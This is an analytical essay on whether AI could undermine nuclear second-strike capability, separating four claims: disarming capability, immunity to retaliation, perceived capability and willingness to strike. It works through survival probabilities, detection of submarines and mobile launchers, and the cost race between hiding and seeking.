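# Separating disarming capability, invulnerability and usable advantage in claims about AI and nuclear deterrence

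## Nuclear retaliation and four separate claims about AI

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect a nuclear response whose harm would outweigh any gain. It does not prevent every kind of conflict. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans did not have enough at stake there to make a nuclear threat believable. Deterrence works best for protecting what a state cares about most, such as its own territory and the survival of its government. A claim that AI will let one country neutralize another's nuclear weapons is a claim about retaliation, so it is hard to judge without knowing how countries preserve their ability to retaliate.

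A threat of nuclear retaliation works only if the victim can still carry it out after being attacked. Strategists call this ability a second-strike capability. A country with thousands of warheads still lacks it if a rival could destroy them all in an hour. Those warheads would deter very little, and the country would have a reason to fire them early in a crisis, before they could be destroyed.

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) is the classic statement of this point. Albert Wohlstetter worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, when most commentators assumed that hydrogen bombs on both sides had made a major war close to impossible. He thought they were confusing the size of a force with its ability to "strike second". The journalist Richard Rovere, for example, had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and a missile for each,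 and the United States had ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only an insane adventurer would attack. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would probably never arrive. Even if the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater, he put each bomber's chance of survival at around one in a million.

That figure is less extreme than it looks. Ten thousand missiles against ten sites is a thousand per site. If each missile had an independent chance of only 1.4 percent of destroying its target, a bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving all thousand. The same reasoning explains why a small force can deter better than a large one. A country with 100 warheads can retaliate with 50 if half survive an attack, while a country with 1,000 can retaliate with only ten if one in a hundred survives. The editors' summary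 in Air & Space Forces Magazine's 1959 reprint of *The Delicate Balance of Terror* says that deterrence depends on what a country would have left after an attack.

How much of a nuclear force must survive an attack is a separate question. The answer depends on what strategists call unacceptable damage, the level of expected harm at which a government will not attack. Physical measurements cannot determine that level. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) asked whether the United States could deter the Soviet Union by guaranteeing only "small damage" to its cities, and gave 10 million Russian deaths as an example.

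### How nuclear forces survive an attack

Countries protect their nuclear weapons by encasing them in concrete, moving them or hiding them, and the larger powers combine these methods so that no single discovery exposes every weapon. The United States has a "triad" of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also put missiles on trucks. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed most of these forces in turn in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation.

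A silo is a hardened underground shaft that holds one long-range missile. It cannot move, and rivals know where it is, but destroying it takes almost a direct hit, preferably with a nuclear weapon, according to Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. Silos also react faster than any other part of the force and have the communications that are hardest to disrupt. They are therefore the natural choice for launch on warning, which means firing retaliatory missiles after sensors detect an attack and before it lands. This allows a silo that would not survive the attack to contribute to retaliation, but a false alarm could start a war. The time available is short because a land-based missile needs only roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and Pimpale estimates that a missile fired on a low path from a submarine could cover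 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

Mobile launchers, by contrast, are large trucks that are easy to destroy if an attacker knows where they are at that moment. Their crews hide them under netting, under bridges and in tunnels, and move them in short bursts at night or under cloud. Decoy vehicles that look and behave like launchers can give an attacker more objects to watch and less confidence in each sighting. The United States has no such trucks because, according to Winter-Levy, Americans would not have tolerated nuclear missiles on their roads.

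Submarines are usually the hardest part of a nuclear force to find. Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic radiation, so navies hunting for them rely mostly on sound, which the ocean distorts and background noise drowns out. Modern submarines can stay submerged for months, have tens of millions of square miles to hide in, and are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, attribute the deterrent value of submarines to how hard they are to detect. A submarine is vulnerable once an enemy finds it, and each one may carry as many as 200 warheads by Winter-Levy's count, so the search matters greatly to both sides.

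Bombers on runways are easy to find, so they survive a missile attack by being elsewhere when it arrives. An air force can disperse them to many airfields, have them take off on warning, or keep some of them in the air. Keeping bombers in the air is expensive, and observers easily overestimate how many are airborne. In the 1950s many Americans believed that a third of their bombers were airborne and ready for combat at all times. Wohlstetter looked up the flying hours and found that each aircraft averaged 31 hours a month, about 4 percent of the time, and that some of those flights carried no bombs.

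A surviving missile is useless if nobody can order its launch. The systems that detect an attack and carry launch orders are together called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The United States has more than 150 of these systems. Infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars detect incoming warheads. Officials must then assess the warning, consult and decide how to respond, and communication links on the ground and in space carry their decision to the crews. Governments protect this chain mainly by duplicating it. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to withstand a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, and others have airborne backups.

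Some states have also prepared for the loss of the whole chain. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may contain an instruction to retaliate. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack killed the national leadership.

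### Three ways to stop retaliation

Suppose that State A leads the world in AI, and that State B is the nuclear-armed rival that A might attack or threaten. What would A have to do to escape B's retaliation? Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that any retaliatory force must clear. It has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy its targets in spite of shelters and evacuation. A simplified version of his list fits in one line:

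warheads that arrive = warheads owned × share that survives × share that receives an order × share that gets past defences

If B owns 300 warheads, a tenth of them survive, two thirds of the survivors receive an order and half of those get through, then ten arrive. Because the three shares multiply, A can prevent any warheads from arriving by reducing just one share to zero, and partial reductions in several shares compound.

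Winter-Levy and Lalwani name three ways to undermine a second strike, which match the three shares. First, A could destroy B's entire nuclear arsenal before B can retaliate, which strategists call a splendid first strike. To do this, A must locate every silo, truck, submarine and bomber and hit them all at nearly the same moment.

Alternatively, A could disable B's NC3. B's weapons would remain intact, but their crews would not receive the order to launch. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to help here, and also the hardest to assess. He suggests that it might only give A more time to search for B's submarines and trucks. B's force would then be disabled only temporarily, and measures like the British letters are meant to prevent a loss of communications from disabling it permanently.

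A's remaining option is to let B fire and stop the missiles in flight. A defence against a full attack would have to track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from cheap decoys, and hit the right ones, all in under half an hour. Missile defence also reduces how much the other two methods must achieve, since, as Pimpale notes, a stronger defence permits a less thorough first strike.

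The one-line sum gives an average, which is a weakness for anyone planning such an attack. A 15 percent chance that one submarine with 200 warheads escapes also averages 30 surviving warheads, but A's leaders would face either none or 200.

Some writers on AI expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to open one or more of these routes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in Goldstein and Salib's summary, expects sensors that find the weapons and billions of tiny drones that disable them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns of a "strategic monopoly" that would upend the nuclear balance. Pimpale similarly expects AI-assisted engineering to make the necessary satellites and interceptors affordable by the mid-2030s.

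### What "A can neutralize B's weapons" might mean

People who make or dispute such forecasts often use a single phrase for at least four different claims about A and B.

One claim is that A has a disarming capability, meaning it can destroy or disable most of B's nuclear forces. This is a claim about weapons, sensors and targets. It always needs a percentage, because "most" might mean 60 percent or 99 percent, and only 100 percent counts as a splendid first strike.

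A different claim is that A is immune to retaliation, meaning that B cannot seriously harm A in return by any route. The relevant measure is damage to A. The number of B's weapons that A has destroyed matters only as far as it affects that damage, and a bomb that arrives by ship counts as much as one that arrives by missile. Damage limitation falls short of immunity because it reduces the harm without preventing it.

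Another claim concerns perceived capability. B and other states may believe that A can disarm B, whether or not it can, and they form this belief from incomplete intelligence. Wohlstetter warned his readers to distinguish what each side knows. Some military writers had argued that a surprise attack was too uncertain to tempt anyone. He answered that they were describing American uncertainty about Soviet missiles, which would not hold back a Soviet planner who knew how many missiles there were and how accurate they were.

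Finally, A's government may be willing to order the attack, given how confident it is that the attack will work. Lalwani asks her listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe it, or might believe it and still not be sure enough to act, since nobody can rehearse a splendid first strike against the real targets.

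One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, so a single possible case where only the first is true disproves the entailment.

| Suppose this is true | This can still be false | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| A can destroy most of B's forces | A is immune to retaliation | A destroys 290 of B's 300 warheads, and the last ten hit A's cities. |
| A is immune to retaliation | A can destroy most of B's forces | A has a perfect missile shield and B has only missiles; B's arsenal is untouched and useless. |
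| A is immune to retaliation | Others believe A can disarm B | A has secretly planted code that would block every launch order B gives. |
| Others believe A can disarm B | A can destroy most of B's forces | A bluffs with faked test results, and B falls for it. |
| Others believe A can disarm B | A is willing to strike | B fears the worst, but A's president distrusts the targeting system. |
| A is willing to strike | A can destroy most of B's forces | A's leaders trust a faulty tracking system and would hit mostly decoys. |

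Some of these cases are more realistic than others. The perfect shield is a counterexample only because B has nothing but missiles. Winter-Levy points out that a real state could deliver a weapon by other means, such as Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a claimed range of thousands of miles, or a bomb smuggled in beforehand. The secret capability is more plausible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) raises the possibility that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised it. Winter-Levy similarly observes that B might not notice if A used AI to get more out of satellite images and intercepts it was already collecting, whereas B could hardly miss A filling an ocean with sensors.

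Belief in a disarming capability could also be dangerous even if the capability does not exist. Miles Brundage, in an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that a state which thinks a rival is close to neutralizing its deterrent could feel an overwhelming need to strike first, even on incomplete information. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect that unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

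The four claims are still related. The more of B's force A can destroy, the less A's shield has to stop, and others will tend to believe in a capability that A has demonstrated. But these are tendencies, and each claim needs its own evidence. Evidence that AI could find most of B's trucks does not establish what B's submarines would do to A, or what A's president would order.

### Two uses of an advantage

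An advantage over a nuclear rival can be usable in two senses. The state that holds it might carry out the strike, or it might seek coercive gain, meaning concessions won by threat alone. Authors define "decisive strategic advantage" in competing ways, but the phrase tends to cover both senses, and Winter-Levy complains that it "conflates a lot of different things".

Secrecy helps A to strike but hinders its threats. The success of a strike depends on what A can actually do, and the strike goes better if B suspects nothing, because a worried B would scatter its launchers and prepare to fire on warning. A threat requires B to believe that A could attack and might. It can succeed even if A has no such capability, and a capability that B has never heard of adds nothing to it.

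Herman Kahn, Wohlstetter's colleague at RAND, was already studying the link between fighting a nuclear war and threatening one. In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, Kahn (1960) distinguished deterring a direct attack from deterring extreme provocations short of that, such as an invasion of an ally, and from deterring smaller offences through tit-for-tat responses. A second-strike force can deter a direct attack. To protect an ally, however, the United States would have to threaten to start the nuclear exchange itself, and that threat would be hard to believe if Soviet retaliation was sure to be unbearable. Kahn wrote that if the United States could accept no retaliatory blow, it had in effect signed a nonaggression treaty with Moscow, with almost 200 million American hostages to guarantee it. He urged critics of defence policy to learn to distinguish first-strike from second-strike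 forces, and credible threats of retaliation from silly ones.

Strategists also usually credit Kahn with the phrase "splendid first strike." In a passage from *On Thermonuclear War* collected in John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), Kahn wrote that the attacker's first and most important objective is to limit damage to himself, so destroying enemy weapons was not an end in itself. By that standard, even a very destructive attack fails if the enemy's surviving weapons do enough harm. RAND's analysts later used the word "splendid" in their war games. According to *Counterforce and Damage Limiting Capability in Central War 1970*, a Cold War study of American forces, the games covered possible American aims ranging from a purely punitive second-strike capability to a "splendid" first-strike capability.

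## Being able to destroy most of a nuclear force

Suppose State B has 100 launchers with three warheads each, and State A attacks all of them at once. A destroys each launcher with probability p, and for now the outcomes are assumed to be independent. On average, 100 × (1 − p) launchers survive. The chance that none survives is p¹⁰⁰.

| p | Launchers surviving, on average | Warheads surviving, on average | Chance that no launcher survives |
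|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 15 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 3 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 90% |
| 0.9995 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 95% |

If A destroys each launcher with probability p = 0.95, it will destroy 95 percent of B's force on average but almost never disarm B completely. Between two and nine launchers would survive in about 93 percent of such attacks, leaving B with six to 27 warheads. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying every launcher, A would have to cut its failure rate from one launcher in 20 to about one in 2,000.

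A's planners must also decide how far to trust their value of p. Suppose they think it 80 percent likely that p is 0.9995, and 20 percent likely that their intelligence has a flaw and p is only 0.95. They would still expect to destroy 99 percent of B's launchers, but the chance of destroying all of them falls from 95 percent to 76 percent. To be 95 percent confident that p is at least 0.9995, A would need about 6,000 consecutive realistic trials without a failure, and it cannot rehearse on B's actual forces.

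Analysts fall back on simulation. *Smaller and Safer*, a 2010 article in Foreign Affairs, modelled first strikes on American and Russian forces to estimate how much would survive to retaliate. It had only ranges for accuracy, reliability and vulnerability, so it ran the model at least 100 times for each set of characteristics. It concluded that each country could go down to 1,000 warheads on no more than 500 launchers without weakening its security. Repeated runs show how much the result depends on the uncertainties in the model, but they cannot reveal a flaw that nobody thought to include.

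Calling a first strike "99 percent effective" could therefore mean that A destroys 99 percent of the launchers on average, that A has a 99 percent chance of destroying them all, or that A's analysts are 99 percent sure of one of those estimates. In the first case, if failures are independent, B still has at least one launcher left in nearly two attacks out of three.

### Failures that many launchers share

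In a real attack, one failure could spare many launchers. Suppose 20 of B's 100 launchers are missile tubes on four submarines, all at sea, and A has only one method of finding submarines. If there is a 10 percent chance that the method fails against all four, A's chance of destroying all 100 launchers cannot exceed 90 percent, even if A never misses a silo or a truck. More warheads and better guidance would not raise that limit.

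If everything else goes perfectly, A still destroys 98 percent of B's launchers on average. If the failures were independent, the same average would give A only a 13 percent chance of destroying them all, so the shared failure makes complete success more likely. It also makes an incomplete attack far worse for A, because 20 launchers with 60 warheads survive when the submarine search fails, whereas independent failures that spoil the attack typically leave two or three launchers.

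A second detection method helps if it fails under different conditions from the first. If two methods each fail 10 percent of the time, and do so independently, they fail together only 1 percent of the time. But real methods may share weaknesses. Pimpale would combine radar satellites with lidar satellites. Synthetic aperture radar works in any weather and can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine. Lidar, a form of laser ranging, could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, but it needs clear skies. A stationary submarine under cloud would escape both. Pimpale thinks that satellites would reveal submarines only temporarily, and that following them consistently would require underwater drones.

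### From finding a launcher to destroying it

The single number p covers four steps. A has to find the launcher, keep track of it until a weapon arrives, get the weapon there in time, and destroy the launcher on arrival:

p = found × still tracked × reached in time × destroyed

If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, p is about 0.96, and A has less than a 2 percent chance of destroying all 100 launchers.

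A can make up for weakness in the last step by firing more weapons. If p is 0.95 only because one warhead in 20 malfunctions or lands too far away, a second warhead for each launcher raises p to 0.9975, and the chance of destroying every launcher rises from 0.6 percent to 78 percent. But a second warhead aimed at the same place doesn't help if the launcher isn't there, so finding and tracking limit what A can destroy, however many warheads it fires.

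Silos are easy to find, so destroying them has depended mainly on accuracy, which has improved greatly. In their 2017 policy brief *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press write that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017, because of better missile guidance and better knowledge of the submarine's own position. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, A would have needed 74 of the older warheads to be 99.9 percent sure of destroying one silo, but would need only three of the newer ones. Lieber and Press conclude that a plausible strike could eliminate even 200 silos. On the same assumption of independence, 600 of the newer warheads would have about an 82 percent chance of destroying all 200, and 800 would have about a 98 percent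 chance.

In a 2018 reply published by the American Physical Society, critics accepted the technical point but doubted that it mattered much. They wrote that only the United States and Russia kept a large part of their weapons in silos, and that both had known for decades that silos were vulnerable, which is one reason neither relied on silos alone. China has since built large silo fields, so the claim about only two countries is out of date. The point about not relying on silos alone still holds, because accuracy does not help an attacker who is aiming at the wrong place.

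AI is most directly relevant to finding and tracking launcher trucks. Winter-Levy, in the 80,000 Hours interview, calls the search for them a classic problem of recognising patterns in a large dataset. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training an algorithm. In most unclassified models, the attacker bombards the whole area where a truck might be. Software that shrinks this area, perhaps by orders of magnitude, reduces the number of warheads needed.

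The size of that area depends heavily on the age of the last sighting. If a truck can average 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, and A's last sighting is ten minutes old when the warhead lands, the truck is somewhere within about 140 square kilometres. After half an hour the area is nine times as large. Roads and terrain narrow it, but the age of the sighting still matters a great deal. The truck's speed does too, since doubling it quadruples the area. Making launchers drive faster is one of the low-tech defences that Winter-Levy mentions.

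Commercial satellites photograph a given place far more often than they did in the late 1980s, but still not often enough to follow a mobile launcher continuously. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, compare the French SPOT satellites of that period with the SkySats that the company Planet operates now. A SPOT satellite cost $200 million to build and could make out details about 10 metres across, and two of them could photograph a given place once a day. A SkySat costs less than $5 million and can make out details half a metre across, and 21 of them pass over a place six times a day on average. Planet hopes to reach 30 passes a day, but that would still leave an average gap of 48 minutes, long enough for the truck in the example to drive 32 kilometres. Finding a launcher in a photograph is much easier than knowing where it is when a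 warhead lands. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, similarly think machine learning could in principle help to locate launchers and submarines, but warn that a disarming strike needs those locations in real time.

AI would most plausibly help find submarines by combining faint signals that mean little separately: sonar, small disturbances that a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and radar images of wakes. It could also speed up the invention of better sensors. Pruet and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have advanced by a century at the old rate, before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. They present this as a thought experiment and say that nobody can yet reliably project AI's effect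 on science. One specific route they point to is superconductors, which are exceptionally sensitive to magnetic anomalies from metal hulls. AI is starting to help in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would be more practical to deploy at sea.

AI can do less to shorten flight time, which depends mainly on distance and speed, but an attacker can still save minutes before launch. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes a 1988 American analysis that found a way to retarget ten land-based missiles in just under 12 minutes. The Air Force fielded the improvements in the 1990s, long before modern AI.

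### Published estimates of vulnerability

The best-known estimate of a complete disarming strike is 20 years old. Lieber and Press (2006), in *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*, used standard unclassified formulas to build a computer model of an American surprise attack on Russia. They aimed the most accurate warheads at the hardest targets and the fastest-arriving at the forces that could react soonest. They also assigned at least one submarine-launched warhead or stealthy cruise missile to every Russian weapon system, so that Moscow would have almost no warning. In the model, the attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and long-range land-based missile. The result held if American weapons were 20 percent less accurate than assumed, or only 70 percent reliable, or if Russian silos were 50 percent harder.

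Those tests vary how well weapons work against targets whose positions A knows. The assumption that A would know nearly all the positions mattered more. Lieber and Press described Russia's nine missile submarines as sitting in port most of the time, with about two patrols a year, down from 60 in 1990, and its truck-mounted missiles as rarely leaving their garrisons. A change in Russia's alert level would be another shared failure, because it would move many launchers at once. *The End of MAD?*, the longer academic version of their argument, says that a strike on an alerted Russian arsenal "would still likely fail". *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007) quotes that line in a published exchange of letters with Lieber and Press.

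Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, disputed the peacetime assumption in *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006). He wrote that hardly anyone in Moscow had ever believed an attack would come without a preceding crisis, and a crisis would give Russia time to disperse. He also doubted that all the mobile missiles stayed at their bases in peacetime. Some evidence suggested that up to a quarter were supposed to be in the field. He thought the true figure might be lower, but that assuming zero was a stretch. Podvig expected Russia to have about 75 mobile missiles by the end of that decade, so a quarter would have meant up to 18 launchers in unknown places.

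Lieber and Press replied beneath Podvig's post that there was little solid evidence either way. They had relied on interviews with a few experts, and claimed only that the entire mobile force was sometimes in garrison. This is narrower than claiming that Russia is vulnerable, because A would have to recognise such a moment and attack before it passed.

A surprise attack in peacetime does make total success much easier. Suppose that B has 20 silos, 60 trucks and the four submarines, and that the trucks are in garrison and two of the submarines are in port. If A can reliably destroy everything at a known address, only the two submarines at sea are hidden, and a 97.5 percent chance of destroying each gives A a 95 percent chance of total success. Once B sends out all its trucks and submarines, there are 64 hidden targets, and A needs a 99.92 percent chance against each for the same overall chance.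 In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale accordingly judges an attack "out of the blue" the most technically feasible version. He writes that Russia and China still keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime.

Lieber and Press's 2006 estimate for China rests on outdated facts. They counted 18 long-range missiles in fixed positions, each with a single warhead that was kept in storage, and fuelling took about two hours. At the accuracy they reported in 2017, three warheads aimed at each missile would have had a 98 percent chance of destroying all 18. They doubted that China would acquire a survivable deterrent within a decade. China now fields road-mobile launchers, and in the 80,000 Hours interview Rodriguez put its missiles in the hundreds. Long (2026), in *History, Strategy, and Technology*, writes of a "transformation of China's nuclear force". The method still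 works, but its 2006 result for China doesn't apply to the current force.

Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green examined the historical record and concluded that American intelligence had been much better at finding hidden Soviet weapons than most scholars believed. Early Soviet missile submarines had short-range missiles, so to threaten the United States they had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy had laid lines of underwater microphones, which used a layer of water that carries sound for hundreds of miles. The microphones gave the rough locations of Soviet submarines, and American attack submarines then followed them, in some cases for a whole patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the ones they were trailing. Lieber and Press go further in their 2017 brief, writing that at times the United States trailed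 every deployed Soviet missile submarine.

The record on trucks is thinner because much of it remains classified. In 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed its SS-25 road-mobile missile, President Reagan's government ordered an urgent programme to target mobile missiles. According to a declassified official history, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the force. In the running example, that would leave B with 25 to 50 launchers and 75 to 150 warheads. American planners were evidently prepared to spend heavily on a capability far short of a splendid first strike. Long and Green think the United States had at least some success in locating these missiles by intercepting radio messages. A stealthy drone meant to watch them continuously was unfinished when the Cold War ended, and the government cancelled it.

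Sceptics usually cite the 1991 Gulf War, in which the United States flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's Scud launchers without one confirmed kill of a mobile launcher. Long and Green consider the comparison misleading. American intelligence had not mapped the Scuds' hiding places in advance, Iraqi crews received orders by landline and courier and so sent few radio signals, and American pilots carried conventional weapons, which need a far more exact location than nuclear ones. A Scud also weighs less than half as much as an SS-25. These are good reasons not to use the Scud hunt to predict how a search for nuclear launchers would go, though a nuclear power could copy the Iraqis' radio silence if it accepted slower and less secure control of its weapons.

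This history shows that, contrary to a common belief, moving does not by itself make a submarine or a truck safe. It does not provide an estimate of p. Long and Green expressly take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any date, and Winter-Levy, who cites their work, says the advantage over Soviet submarines was never enough for a splendid first strike.

### The cost of hiding and the cost of seeking

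So far we have assumed that B does not respond as A improves. In practice it would, and Pimpale's June 2026 article is largely about who could afford to keep going. The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. In Pimpale's missile defence example, if a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender goes bankrupt first. If AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the defender can outbuild the attacker. The same reasoning applies to the hunt for launchers. B can build more silos, trucks and submarines, but it loses the race if A can find and destroy each new one for less than B paid for it.

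Pimpale expects hardware costs to fall about tenfold by the mid-2030s. In his example, that would bring the interceptor's cost down to $1 million, only matching the missile's. The reversal of the cost ratio that he describes would require a hundredfold cut.

Pimpale's evidence for cheaper hardware comes from the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 percent. Pimpale regards most of this as mental work that AI could do. If AI did all of it for free, total spending would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold reduction would also require the remaining costs of building and launching, which include welders, technicians and materials, to fall by two thirds or more. Pimpale's partial answer is that mental work also makes bought-in components expensive.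 A star tracker, the camera used to work out which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand, because the maker spreads the cost of testing and design over very few units.

Costs can fall sharply without advanced AI. Fetter and Sankaran put the cost of reaching low orbit at about $65,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle and $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, a more than 40-fold drop. But the Shuttle figure dates from the 1980s and the Falcon Heavy first carried a satellite in 2019, so rivals had decades to adjust. They could also buy or copy the cheaper technology. China launched more than 400 satellites in about two years. Pimpale's scenario requires A's costs to fall while B's stay the same, so A must keep its AI, and whatever the AI designs, away from B.

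B also has cheaper options than building more launchers to match A. When p is 0.999 and B has 100 launchers, A has a 90 percent chance of destroying them all. If B doubles its force to 200 launchers, A's chance falls only to 82 percent. If B instead keeps 100 launchers but makes them slightly harder to destroy, so that p drops to 0.99, A's chance falls to 37 percent. Tunnels, decoy trucks and netting over roads could all have that effect. Comparing the price of A's weapons with the price of B's launchers leaves out these measures, many of which, according to Winter-Levy, don't require technological parity with A.

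Decoys also have limits. Lieber and Press wrote in 2006 that China would need close to a thousand fake silos to be as hard a target as Russia, and that its commanders would always wonder whether American sensors could tell the real ones apart. But A is also unsure which targets are real, so it risks running short of warheads if it strikes every object that resembles a launcher, or missing some real ones if it strikes only the likeliest.

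AI also gives B new ways to deceive A. Fetter and Sankaran expect the technologies that expose mobile forces to also help states mislead those searching for them. Horowitz and colleagues describe two weaknesses of the neural networks that A would use in its search. Spoofing presents a trained network with an input designed to make it give a wrong answer with high confidence, a problem that had no known solution when they wrote in 2019. Data poisoning corrupts the examples from which the network learns. B is well placed to poison A's data because it controls much of what A can observe. It might parade trucks with features that its real force lacks, or vary its patrols to create misleading patterns in A's satellite images. At sea, B could play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

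Deception of this kind could damage A's plan more than a few extra trucks would. If A uses one model to recognise all of B's launchers, a trick that works once may work everywhere, causing the kind of shared failure that capped A's chances at 90 percent. A could train several models on different data and compare their results with human judgement, but all of them would still depend on what B let A see.

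Pimpale replies that A can adapt faster. He accepts that B could build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly, and that preserving the ability to retaliate tends to be easier than defending against it. But he argues that A's AI would help design a counter to each countermeasure, and estimates that A could be ready to strike two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead. He also accepts that A's speed has a limit, because research eventually has to wait for experiments, however capable AI becomes. Sensors for hunting submarines, for example, need trials in real water against something that behaves like a submarine.

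*The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020) treats mobile missiles and the systems that hunt them as technologies that evolve together, so a forecast that holds either one fixed will mislead. Tom Stefanick worked through many such moves and countermoves for submarines and, according to Winter-Levy, concluded that missile submarines would probably remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. Winter-Levy adds that low endurance and limited covert communications hamper underwater drones, that making even part of the ocean transparent would take an enormous number of them, and that some sensors would have to sit in waters where B could sabotage them. These objections are strong against today's drones but weaker against Pruet and colleagues' thought experiment, in which a century of progress arrives in ten years. Rodriguez likewise argued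 in the interview that the reassuring forecasts assume B has time to respond.

The Cold War gives one measure of how long a response takes. American submarines were trailing Soviet ones by the late 1960s. In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced Delta-class submarines, whose longer-range missiles could reach the United States from waters near home. The Soviet navy could protect the submarines there, and American microphones worked poorly in those waters. The US Navy responded with ships that towed long sonar arrays and with listening devices it could lay at short notice. Long, writing in 2026, judges that American dominance under the sea began to erode only at the very end of the Cold War, and then only modestly. A spy ring inside the US Navy also informed the Soviet navy's behaviour. B might lack such help, and it cannot design a countermeasure to a detection method it doesn't know about.

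## Being immune to retaliation

The share of launchers that State A destroys does not by itself determine how much harm State B can do in return. Some of B's surviving missiles may never leave the ground, and A may intercept some of those that do. Counted by launcher, the earlier sum for the average number of warheads that reach A becomes

arriving warheads = surviving launchers × warheads on each × chance of launch × chance of getting past defences

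Suppose B has 100 launchers with three warheads each. A destroys 95 percent of the launchers, 90 percent of the surviving launchers fire, and A intercepts 80 percent of the warheads in flight. On average, 5 × 3 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 2.7 warheads reach A.

A has an 80 percent chance of stopping each warhead, so when a launcher fires its three warheads, the chance that A stops them all is 0.8³, or about 51 percent, and the chance that at least one gets through is about 49 percent. Each of B's original launchers therefore has a 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.49 chance, or about 2.2 percent, of landing a warhead on A, and the chance that none of the 100 does is about 11 percent. If A destroys 99 percent of the launchers instead of 95 percent, 0.54 warheads arrive on average and the chance that none does rises to 64 percent. That still leaves A with about a 36 percent chance of losing a city.

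These figures assume that A's interceptors succeed or fail independently, but a new kind of decoy might fool all of them. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the defence stops everything and a 20 percent chance that it stops nothing. If A has destroyed 95 percent of the launchers, an average of 2.7 warheads still arrive. But A now has an 80 percent chance of escaping unharmed and nearly a 20 percent chance of a much heavier attack, typically with 13 or 14 warheads. A government might therefore accept the risk with only one of these two defences, even though the average is the same.

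### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that B fires only after A's warheads have landed. Under launch on warning, B's silos would be empty by then. Twenty of B's launchers are silos. If they all fire on warning, with the same 90 percent reliability and 80 percent interception, about 10.8 of their warheads arrive. The 80 trucks and submarine tubes add another 2.2 if A destroys 95 percent of them, for a total of 13, compared with 2.7 before. Destroying 99 percent of the trucks and tubes lowers the total only to 11.2.

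Launch on warning is hard to do well. *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (Glaser and Fetter 2016), an article about American nuclear strategy towards China, lists the steps required in 30 minutes or less: satellites detect the launch, officers inform the country's leaders, the leaders give an order, and the crews carry it out. (MAD is mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing an attack.) Apart from the risk of a false alarm, even careful procedures may fail to produce a launch during a real attack.

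Pimpale lists suppressing launch on warning among the attacker's requirements. He doubts that A could hack the warning system outright, but he cites the skill of Anthropic's Mythos model at finding software vulnerabilities as a sign that AI could help to confuse or delay the warning, or make B's officers trust it less. The other method he gives is to use weapons that arrive before B can react. Either method would have to work against all the silos, because if even five fired in time, an average of 2.7 warheads would land, as many as A let through in the original example.

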